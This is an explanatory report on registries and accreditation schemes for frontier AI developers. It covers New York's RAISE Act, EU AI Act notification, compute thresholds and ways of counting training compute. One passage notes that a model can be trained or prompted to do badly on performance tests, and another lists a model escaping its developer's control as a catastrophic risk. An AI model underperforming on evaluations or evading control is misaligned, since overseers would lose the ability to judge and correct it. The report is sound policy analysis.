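# How registries and accreditation schemes for frontier AI training are screened and verified

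## What AI registries and accreditation schemes are, and which ones exist

A register, or registry, of frontier AI is an official list of the companies that train the largest AI models, or of the models, training runs, computing sites or auditors connected with them. Most recent laws identify these companies by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Duties apply above a set threshold, commonly 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and a company that trains a model above it is a frontier developer. New York and California add a revenue test and reserve their heavier duties for "large" frontier developers.

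Governments keep AI registries for much the same reasons they register companies, food plants and laboratories. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives company registration as the basic case: a company names an agent to accept legal papers on its behalf, and others can then take it to court. Officials can also use a registry to see whom a rule covers, which they need to know before they can enforce it. In AI, officials have mostly known only what developers chose to tell them.

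### Notification, registration, licensing and accreditation

Under a notification duty, a company tells an authority that it has done something or plans to do it, and there may be no further step. For example, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to report to the federal government. The order did not provide for a public list, so the public learned nothing from it about any particular company.

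In a registration scheme, developers submit information and are added to a list. The clearest AI example is New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The relevant section, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a state office, and requires the office to publish a list of those that have filed. The list will show which companies accept that they are large frontier developers and have filed a statement of who owns them, but not whether anyone checked the statement.

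Licensing decides who may take up an activity. A doctor's licence shows patients that an authority looked at the doctor's qualifications before the first consultation and can withdraw its permission. Accreditation is a finding that a body is competent or trustworthy enough for a stated role. McKernon and colleagues recount how the US Federal Aviation Administration delegates some of its safety work to companies in the industry, letting them certify certain aspects of aircraft design and production themselves. Such delegation shows that the agency trusts a company with a job, but it is little evidence of how well the company does it. After a string of failures and crashes at Boeing, investigators found shortcomings in the company's certification work. The AI counterpart is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government designates to assess AI developers or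 models.

A scheme's name is a poor guide to how much checking it involves. The US Federal Select Agent Program uses the label "registration", yet officials inspect the laboratories that handle its listed pathogens and toxins, and run background checks on key staff. New York's statute resembles a licensing scheme because it forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing. However, a company meets this condition by filing the required information and paying its share of the costs. The section sets no test that an applicant must pass and gives the office no stated ground for refusing an applicant.

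### Inflated and incomplete registers

A register is inflated if it lists parties that are ineligible, fictitious or defunct, or lists the same party twice. It is incomplete if it omits parties that were legally required to register. Which problem to expect depends mostly on what a party gains from being listed.

A duty register is a list on which being listed mainly brings obligations. Companies therefore have a reason to stay off it, and its typical fault is incompleteness. McKernon and colleagues name two motives for AI developers to avoid such a register, the time that reporting takes and the wish to escape further regulation. New York adds a financial motive by dividing the cost of administering its law among large frontier developers. The duties bind a company whether or not it has registered, but a company that registers concedes that they apply to it, while one that doesn't can still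 argue that its models fall below the threshold.

The fines for not filing are small relative to the size of the companies concerned. New York's office can levy $1,000 for each day without a filing, or $365,000 over a year. That is about 0.07 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million, the threshold for the "large" category. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), adds that the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that a missing disclosure statement counts as a violation. McKernon and colleagues had argued for fines set as a percentage of turnover, as in European data protection law, where the ceiling is 4 per cent. For the same company, that would be $20 million. The largest developers also risk their reputations if they don't file, because people expect to see them on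 the list. The small fines therefore matter more for a company that few people know is near the threshold.

A benefit register is one where listing mainly brings access or business. This gives applicants a reason to get on it falsely, so these registers typically suffer from inflation, meaning they include parties that don't qualify. One example is the US Commerce Department's list of validated end users (VEUs). A foreign buyer or data centre on the list can receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. Screeners need to keep out applicants who misstate who they are and remove those who no longer qualify, but they don't need to search for eligible buyers who haven't applied.

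A single clause can move a register from one type towards the other. McKernon and colleagues would require business users of AI to check that the models they use are registered, and would give each registered developer a digital certificate and a visible mark. Developers that stayed off the register would then lose customers, which should make the register more complete. However, developers not entitled to the mark would also have more reason to want it. They propose marks that resist counterfeiting, but these would not prevent a developer from obtaining a real mark with a false filing. Models below the threshold also need no entry, so a customer who cannot find a model on the register cannot tell whether its developer is exempt or in breach.

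### From the Carnegie proposal to the first statutes

Early algorithm registers had little to do with frontier developers. New York City set one up by mayoral order in 2019 to list the algorithmic tools its agencies used. China created a register of recommendation algorithms in 2021 and later extended it to generative AI.

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), a commentary published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July 2023, brought the idea of a national register for the largest models to a wide audience. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was then Carnegie's president, and Tim O'Reilly was a technology publisher. They proposed that developers of models above a threshold set slightly beyond GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, should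 confidentially tell the government their models' size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Developers would not have to hand over the models themselves. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, and a developer could lose its registration for a deceptive filing.

The proposal describes registration as a light measure with no other substantive requirements, and as a foundation for licensing if that later proves necessary. Registration is closer to licensing than this suggests, because if nobody may use an unregistered model and the government can remove a model from the registry, removal amounts to a ban. The scheme still differs from licensing in that the government can remove a model only for a defective disclosure, while a licensing authority could also act on its view of the model's safety.

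Hadfield and colleagues also expected most compliance to come from people who mean no harm. They counted this in the proposal's favour because those who evade a simple filing requirement would draw closer scrutiny. However, the register cannot identify these evaders, so officials would need another way of learning that they exist.

Executive Order 14110 came three months later. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, describes it as the first compute threshold put into effect. According to Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that reviewed AI regulation in 2024, the order had two triggers: training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and possessing a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 FLOP per second. The second trigger applied to computing capacity before anyone had used it. A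 cluster at that limit would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations at its full theoretical speed, and longer in practice because real clusters run slower.

Developers of the covered models had to report, on an ongoing basis, any current or planned training and the physical and cyber protections around it. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the numerical values a model acquires in training), how the weights were secured, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model fail or misbehave. No model at the time had crossed the threshold. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, so there was little time to learn whether companies would report fully or whether officials could tell if they had not.

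By then McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield as an author and Cuéllar and O'Reilly as collaborators, had turned the Carnegie idea into a detailed design. A national agency would run the register itself. Developers would register a model before deploying it publicly, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Each entry would include the model's parameter count, training compute, data sources, general architecture, hardware, security measures and the results of any evaluations by the developer. Nearly all of this would stay confidential, but anyone could use a search page to check whether a given model was registered. McKernon and colleagues left out licensing because they considered methods for testing AI safety too immature to determine who should get permission.

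Because they tie registration to deployment, a developer could train a very large model, use it only inside the company and never have to register it. Executive Order 14110 had applied earlier, when training was still being planned.

Legislators took up parts of these designs. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. The state's later law, SB 53, relies on developers to publish information. New York created a register of companies. Its disclosure statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, but none of the technical details central to both proposals.

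### The schemes in December 2026

The table lists the main national and state measures. Several are reporting duties that do not produce a list of developers, but they are included because they serve some of the purposes that a register would serve elsewhere.

| Jurisdiction and measure | Who enters or reports | Trigger | Status, December 2026 | Check before listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" notify the European Commission | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | In force since August 2025 | None before notification; the Commission decides if a provider contests its status |
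| EU: AI Act, high-risk database | Providers of high-risk systems | Type of use, such as education or law enforcement | Adopted 2024; high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 at the earliest | Conformity assessment is a separate duty |
| New York: RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Portal open; registration due by 1 January 2027 | None in the statute |
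| California: SB 53 | Frontier developers publish documents and report incidents | Same thresholds as New York | In force since January 2026 | No register |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Frontier developers, with duties similar to California's plus independent audits | Frontier development | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Audits test compliance, not entry |
| China: algorithm registry | Providers of recommendation and generative algorithms | Capacity to influence public opinion or mobilise people; generating content | In force since 2022, later extended | Self-assessment under the original rules, due within ten days of release |
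| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Developers of the largest models report safety measures to the science ministry | Compute threshold set by decree | In force since January 2026 | A report, not a listing |
| US federal: Executive Order 14110 | Developers and owners of large clusters | 10^26 operations, or 10^20 FLOP per second | Revoked January 2025 | None |
| US federal: FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Frontier developers | 10^26 operations | Pending in the House | Not settled |

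New York is furthest along in registering frontier developers by name, though it launched its registration portal only in November 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to use the portal. Users must confirm that they are authorised to act for the developer, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), but this checks only the filer's authority, not the contents of the filing. In September, Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported the first full-time appointment to the office responsible. Governor Hochul has since opened a state centre to test advanced models, but it can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026).

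No country is known to run a general public register of AI training runs, though this is based on the better-known schemes, not a survey of every jurisdiction. The closest equivalents are New York's list of companies and the list of systemic-risk models that the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish. Neither would let an outsider look up a particular run, see how much compute the developer declared for it, and compare that figure with anything else.

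In the United States, much now depends on Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that federal attempts to override state AI laws have so far consisted of an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would be a statute if passed. Its original text barred states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. A filing of only names and owners does not clearly fall under any of these areas, so the bill might have left New York's list in place while removing the duties that give it a purpose.

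That clause is changing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan released a summary on 19 November under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand, but the full text was still unpublished at the end of the month. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress under a Republican president, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects that division to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster. If they do, a developer could soon face several state registers with different forms and different definitions of who belongs on them.

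## Deciding who must register: compute thresholds and how training compute is counted

The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, while New York and California set their thresholds at 10^26, so some models fall between the two. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A company that releases a new model of that size in Europe today has to notify the Commission, but the model doesn't make it a frontier developer in New York or California. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, the largest training runs would grow from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about a year and a half, so models between the two thresholds are likely to be former leaders or to come from developers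 somewhat behind the leading ones.

A developer can also pass 10^26 FLOP but fall below the states' $500 million revenue threshold for "large" developers. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP of training costs about $7 million. At that price, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million, and the price of computation has been falling. A start-up could raise that sum from investors long before it earns $500 million. It would be a frontier developer with the lighter state duties and would not have to appear on New York's list. Young companies avoid some paperwork under the revenue test, but officials are also least likely to know about them.

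The EU also has a lower threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that took 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech does not count. Providers of general-purpose models have documentation duties, but they need not notify anyone unless the model also meets a test for systemic risk. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

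### Two ways to count

Developers estimate their training compute, and there are two standard ways to do it. The hardware method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s. U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieved on average. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish, so utilisation in language model training is typically only 20 to 60 per cent. H depends on the number format, because a chip handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The developer must use the peak speed for the format it trained in. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

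The parameter method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, and D is the number of training tokens, the fragments that developers split text into. For each token, the model makes a prediction in a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter. A backward pass then calculates how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so P should include only those.

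Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and its training data came to about 15.6 trillion tokens. The parameter method gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A more detailed calculation, which allows for the extra work that long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7 per cent more.

We can use the hardware method as a check by calculating how long Meta's cluster would have needed to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, for a combined peak of about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster would have needed 68 days. According to Erben and colleagues, large runs usually take two to four months, so the two methods are consistent.

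The fit is loose, however, because it depends on the assumed utilisation. At 20 per cent the cluster would need 136 days, and at 60 per cent it would need 45. Someone who knew only the number and type of chips, and assumed a run of two to four months, could estimate the total at anywhere from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. That range would show that the model was above the EU threshold, but not quite that it was below the American one.

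Developers know their own running times and utilisation, so they can estimate training compute much more accurately. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models in a database kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier work that they cite put the largest difference at about a factor of two. Differences of this size don't matter for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, which falls between the two thresholds by either method. But a developer whose model is close to a threshold could get one honest estimate above it and another below.

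The Commission lets providers use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. The two methods differ by more than this, by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues proposed that developers submit both estimates and that the regulator take their geometric mean (the square root of their product). With a gap of 1.4, each estimate would lie within about 20 per cent of the final figure. The Commission didn't require this, but providers must document their method and assumptions.

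One of the Commission's own worked examples shows how unreliable a compute estimate can be when utilisation is assumed rather than measured. For a language model with one billion parameters and 370,000 hours of H100 time, the Commission assumes 50 per cent utilisation and calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the parameter method, a model of that size would need about 110 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, but the largest training set in the Commission's other examples is 36 trillion. Either the chips ran well below 50 per cent utilisation, or the hours included work that the parameter formula leaves out. Measuring utilisation would help determine which, and a developer training near a threshold has little excuse not to do so.

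### What goes into the total

The formulas are simple, but a developer must also decide which computation to count. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, and its recitals mention pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Pre-training is the large initial run on general data. Post-training is what follows, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower rule that counts computation only if it updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state.

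| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and the provider's own fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count if other models could learn from the same data |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training the larger "parent" model in distillation | Does not count | Does not count |
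| Training existing models that the developer builds into a new one | Counts | Depends on the technique; sometimes only the largest model counts |
| Failed experiments whose results the developer discards | Does not count | Does not count |

Not long ago, it was an open question whether to count post-training at all. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, which shares its main title with the JRC study, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued for counting only pre-training. They wrote that the known relationships between compute and performance are based on pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to training compute. They also thought it impractical to measure a model again each time someone fine-tuned it.

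The second of these reasons has weakened. The Chinese company DeepSeek put roughly 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model into post-training, and Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, admit that they would not have expected this a year earlier. Even a small amount of post-training can greatly improve a model. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that the gain can match that from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Counting post-training makes the total more complete, but the total still measures only the compute used, which may greatly understate the improvement.

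The choice of formula also matters for reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to work out each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning step would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. The hardware method counts both steps automatically, as long as they run on the developer's own chips.

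Whether a developer has to notify can depend on how the rules count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material written by another model. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens to train a model with 40 billion. Generating the tokens takes only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Training the smaller model takes another 2.4 × 10^24. The total under the Commission's rule is 1.04 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. Under the rule that Erben and colleagues proposed, it would be 2.4 × 10^24, well below the threshold. If the developer kept only one token in ten and still needed 10 trillion, the Commission's total would rise to about 8.2 × 10^25, because its rule also counts discarded samples.

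Exempting public synthetic data is sensible because nobody may be able to tell it apart from other public text. But read literally, the exemption would also let a developer lower its own compute count by publishing the data it generated. Erben and colleagues preferred to leave reusable data out of the count altogether, since a company that buys such data may not know how much compute was used to produce it.

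Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger parent, opens a larger gap because the smaller model's total excludes the parent's training compute. A company could train a very large model, keep it in-house and sell only a distilled version with a count below 10^25. It might never have to notify the Commission of the parent either, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The Commission does treat internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others. It is unclear from the Commission's examples whether making training material for a commercial model qualifies.

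The two approaches can differ tenfold when a developer builds a model out of existing ones. If a developer joins ten separately trained models of 10^25 FLOP each into one mixture-of-experts model, the total under the Commission's rule is 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, because the combined model may not be much more capable than its parts. They concede that a developer could use their method to hide compute, though they had seen no sign of anyone doing so.

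### Modifying another company's model

Under the Commission's working test, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that exceeds the threshold must also notify the Commission of the new model if the original carried systemic risk. The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. The Commission expects few modifications to meet it at present.

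Many developers keep their training compute secret. If the modifier can neither find nor estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the substitute is only about a quarter of the ordinary limit, which gives modifiers a good reason to make their own estimate.

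The one-third test can also let a model cross the main threshold without anyone having to notify the Commission. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the second company has used less than a third of the original amount, so it does not become a provider. If the first company had done the extra training itself, it would have had to notify, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model as part of that model's lifecycle. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could decide such a case differently.

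### When a developer knows that it will cross the line

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of when "it becomes known" that it will. The second condition matters more because it can apply before training begins. Erben and colleagues identify six points at which a developer learns something about the total compute its training will use.

| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of notifying then |
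|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design ideas, approximate model size, maximum compute available | Very high uncertainty |
| 2. Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count, amount of data | Compute estimate still quite uncertain |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Results of smaller test runs, tested architecture | The method may still change |
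| 4. Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, chips set aside for the run | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| 5. Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | Late for prevention |
| 6. End of training | Typically 2–6 months after the start | Final total | Too late for prevention |

They prefer the fourth point, when the developer has finished its test runs and can estimate the total compute with confidence but has not yet used most of it. Earlier notification would give officials more time, but developers would be filing about models they may redesign or never train. The Commission similarly expects providers to estimate their compute before the large pre-training run begins, since they will have planned and reserved it by then. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute for the rest of the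 model's life, because later training can still push the total above the threshold.

The legal deadline weakens the case for the fourth point somewhat. If a developer commits its chips three days before a 68-day training run and takes the full two weeks to notify, the notification arrives on the eleventh day, when about a sixth of the computing is done. Erben and colleagues also give inconsistent estimates of how much warning is realistic. In their table, developers commit resources at most two weeks before training, but in their summary they recommend a first notification when the developer settles its compute allocation, typically three to four weeks before. They drew on limited public information and informal conversations with company staff, so all these timings are approximate.

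Officials also learn little about risk from early notification, because there is no trained model to examine yet. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest follow-up submissions once training is complete and again once the model is final. If a developer updates a model continuously, training has no clear beginning and no single commitment of resources, so they would instead have the developer notify officials when it adopts a training plan that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

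### Is compute the right test?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made a prominent case against compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. She argued that the link between compute and capability is becoming harder to predict, and that smaller models often outperform larger ones. Better data and training techniques can improve a model without much more compute. She saw no clear scientific justification for setting the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and thought fixed numbers would soon be out of date.

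Models can improve with little or no extra training compute. A model used to need about 34 billion parameters to score 80 per cent on GSM8K, a standard test of mathematical reasoning. Researchers have since raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45 to 68 per cent with only about 2 per cent more training compute. Models such as OpenAI's o1 also give better answers when they compute for longer during use, which training compute totals don't include.

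There is better evidence that compute predicts general ability. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models, in which those with larger training runs tended to predict the next token better. Compute also helps to predict average performance over many tasks, though not performance on any single one. The small models that do well on one mathematics test appear to lack the broader reasoning of large ones. Hooker's objection is therefore strongest when a regulator is worried about a particular skill, such as hacking, which a developer might add to a small model with little extra compute.

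Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold should serve only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations should then determine what safety measures those models need. Compute has practical advantages over other measures for this purpose. A developer can estimate it before training, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the model's design. Developers can't run performance tests until a model exists, and they can train or prompt the model to do badly on them. A threshold based on cost would require someone to decide whether to count salaries and failed experiments.

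The filter argument works well for models that a register includes unnecessarily, because their developers lose little more than the time it takes to file. It works less well for capable models that fall below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can still designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as carrying systemic risk. New York's list depends on two numerical thresholds, so it leaves out any developer whose models all stay below 10^26 FLOP, however capable those models are.

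Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game, since a developer that cuts its training compute will usually end up with a weaker model. This is true of cuts in the computation itself but less true of the count, which a developer can lower through distillation or public synthetic data without weakening its model as much. This protection against gaming weakens as a regulator allows more exceptions.

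Erben and colleagues largely accept Hooker's criticism of the numbers chosen. They would raise the EU threshold, which was still 10^25 in December 2026, to 10^26 and then review it twice a year, aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Raising the threshold would keep the workload manageable, but it would also exempt older models whose capabilities have not changed. A regulator that wanted to cover every model above a certain capability level would have to lower the threshold instead, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same level.

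How urgent the choice is depends on how many models cross 10^25, but the JRC study's forecasts vary too widely to give much guidance. Its estimates of the cumulative number for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. An office could examine 25 models with some care, but could do little more than record the notifications for 2,000.

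## What developers must file and who reads it

A developer that knows it is over a threshold must tell the authorities, and what they can check depends on what it sends them. Suppose a privately owned company has trained a chatbot using 2 × 10^26 FLOP, earns $2 billion a year, and offers the chatbot to the public in New York, the EU and China. It must file in all three places. New York learns who owns the company, the European Commission learns how much compute it used, and the Cyberspace Administration of China receives the company's assessment of its own algorithm.

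### New York: names, addresses and owners

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the chatbot company must file a disclosure statement giving its identity, every name under which it does business, its main address and the address of each office in the state. It must also name a first, second and third contact person to take questions from officials.

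The ownership rules are more demanding, at least for private companies, which must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more or did so in the previous five years. Suppose the chatbot company's founder owns 40 per cent, a cloud provider 12 per cent and a fund 4 per cent, and an early investor sold a 6 per cent stake three years ago. The statement would have to list all of them except the fund.

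For a publicly traded company, the threshold for naming owners is 50 per cent, and former owners need not be named. A subsidiary of a listed group would name its parent, while a listed company with many small shareholders might have nobody to name. The chatbot company would therefore tell New York much less about its ownership after going public. Officials would still have some information about its owners, because US securities rules already require large shareholders of listed companies to disclose their stakes.

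The section doesn't require companies to report training compute or revenue, so officials can't tell from the disclosure statement whether a company meets the definition of a large frontier developer. The penalty for false information doesn't apply to a compute figure that the company never had to give. The National Law Review advises developers to write a memorandum recording their model classifications, compute assumptions, affiliates' revenue and any exceptions that apply. An official checking a company's status would learn more from this memorandum than from the disclosure statement, but section 1428 doesn't require the company to submit it.

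New York could probably add training compute to the form without a new law, because the statement must contain whatever information the state office requires. The office sits within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which can make rules to carry out the law, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California gave its agency no such broad power. DFS has issued guidance on how and when to file, but neither the National Law Review nor The Paypers reports a rule on how staff should check a statement.

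A company must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes hands or the reported information changes materially. The section doesn't define a material change, so the company has to judge whether, for example, a new investor with a 5 per cent stake counts. After notice and a hearing, the $1,000 daily fine also applies to false information that a company leaves uncorrected. However, the section doesn't assign anyone to look for errors.

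Registered companies also pay for the scheme. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budgeted $10.4 million to implement the RAISE Act, for computer systems and a compliance team. If ten companies shared a bill of that size equally, each would owe about $1 million, far more than a year of daily fines. If the office catches a company that stayed off the list, the penalty includes an amount equal to the company's unpaid share.

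### Who reads the New York filings

The filings go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Its first full-time appointee was Marc Gilman, the deputy director responsible for the RAISE Act. Gilman is a technology lawyer who, Spangler reported, had run compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, DFS staff with experience in cybersecurity and technology regulation were already working on the law, and more full-time staff were due to join them. The state had not said how large the office would become. Few companies are likely to meet both the compute and revenue tests, so even a small team could read every disclosure statement closely, but the statements will contain little to examine.

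In September, several outlets reported that developers would have to register from November. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) described registration in November as mandatory but gave 1 January 2027 as the start of the formal duty. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November and gave companies until 1 January to use it, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) later reported. Companies can therefore wait until the January deadline to register without breaking any rule.

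DIGIT will also receive documents that reveal more than the disclosure statement. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its own models. DWT defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. In that incident, a model must do one of several listed things, such as help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. DFS wants each summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter, according to the National Law Review. Over the two years between routine renewals, the chatbot company would file one disclosure statement and eight of these summaries, unless it and the office agreed on a different schedule.

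The summaries can cover models the public has never seen, so they may be the state's best view of what happens inside a company. But the company writes them and chooses what to include. According to DWT, the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and requires a company that redacts the documents it publishes to keep the full versions for five years. An investigator who obtained them could check whether the redactions hid something the company should have disclosed.

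Other state bodies will also examine developers' work. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. The state's new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, which explain how the companies manage catastrophic risk. According to Engadget, more than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private partnership. They will examine whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them and whether they produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. Such tests could show that a model behaves worse than its developer claims, but they are unlikely to reveal a hidden owner or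 an understated compute figure.

The public will see much less than DIGIT does. The published list will omit contact persons, and section 1428 does not make clear whether the list will include addresses and owners. Starting in 2028, DFS must also report anonymised, aggregated information on safety incidents each year.

### The EU: evidence, objections and designation

In the EU, the chatbot company files information about its model under the procedure set out in the European Commission's *Article 52*, which includes a two-week deadline for notification. A training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP passes the notification threshold of 10^25 when it is 5 per cent complete, so the company should know before training starts that it will have to notify.

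The notification must include enough information to show that the model meets the threshold. A company has little reason to fake this evidence, because crossing the threshold mainly brings duties. A figure just below the threshold is more suspicious, but a company with such a figure doesn't have to send a notification. The evidence can still help the Commission by showing how a developer counts its compute. If the developer later claims that another model falls just short, staff can ask whether it used the same method.

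When it notifies the Commission, the provider can also argue that its model's specific characteristics mean it doesn't pose systemic risks even though it meets the threshold. For example, the developer may have trained so inefficiently that the model is far weaker than others with the same training compute. The provider has to prove its case, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack sufficient support. Article 52 doesn't set a deadline for that decision.

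The European Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative if it learns that the provider failed to notify it, or if it finds systemic risks using criteria in an annex to the AI Act. A scientific panel can prompt such a decision with a formal alert. In its answers to common questions, the Commission lists a model's level of autonomy and its use of tools as factors that can be decisive.

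Once six months have passed since the Commission designated a model based on the annex, the provider can ask it to reconsider, and can ask again six months after a refusal. Each request must give new, objective and detailed reasons. A provider that notified the Commission of its model, argued for an exception and lost has no set route under Article 52 for reopening the question, even if its model later looks harmless compared with newer ones.

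### The missing or unconfirmed EU list

Article 52 requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but sets no date for first publication. It is unclear whether the list had appeared by December 2026. The Commission's page for the article links to its guidelines but not to a list.

Even a published list could omit some models that the Commission has been notified about. Developers may have to notify it before they start training, and competitors would learn from a public entry at that stage that a large model was coming. The Commission has to protect trade secrets and confidential business information when it publishes, so it might wait until a model's release to list it.

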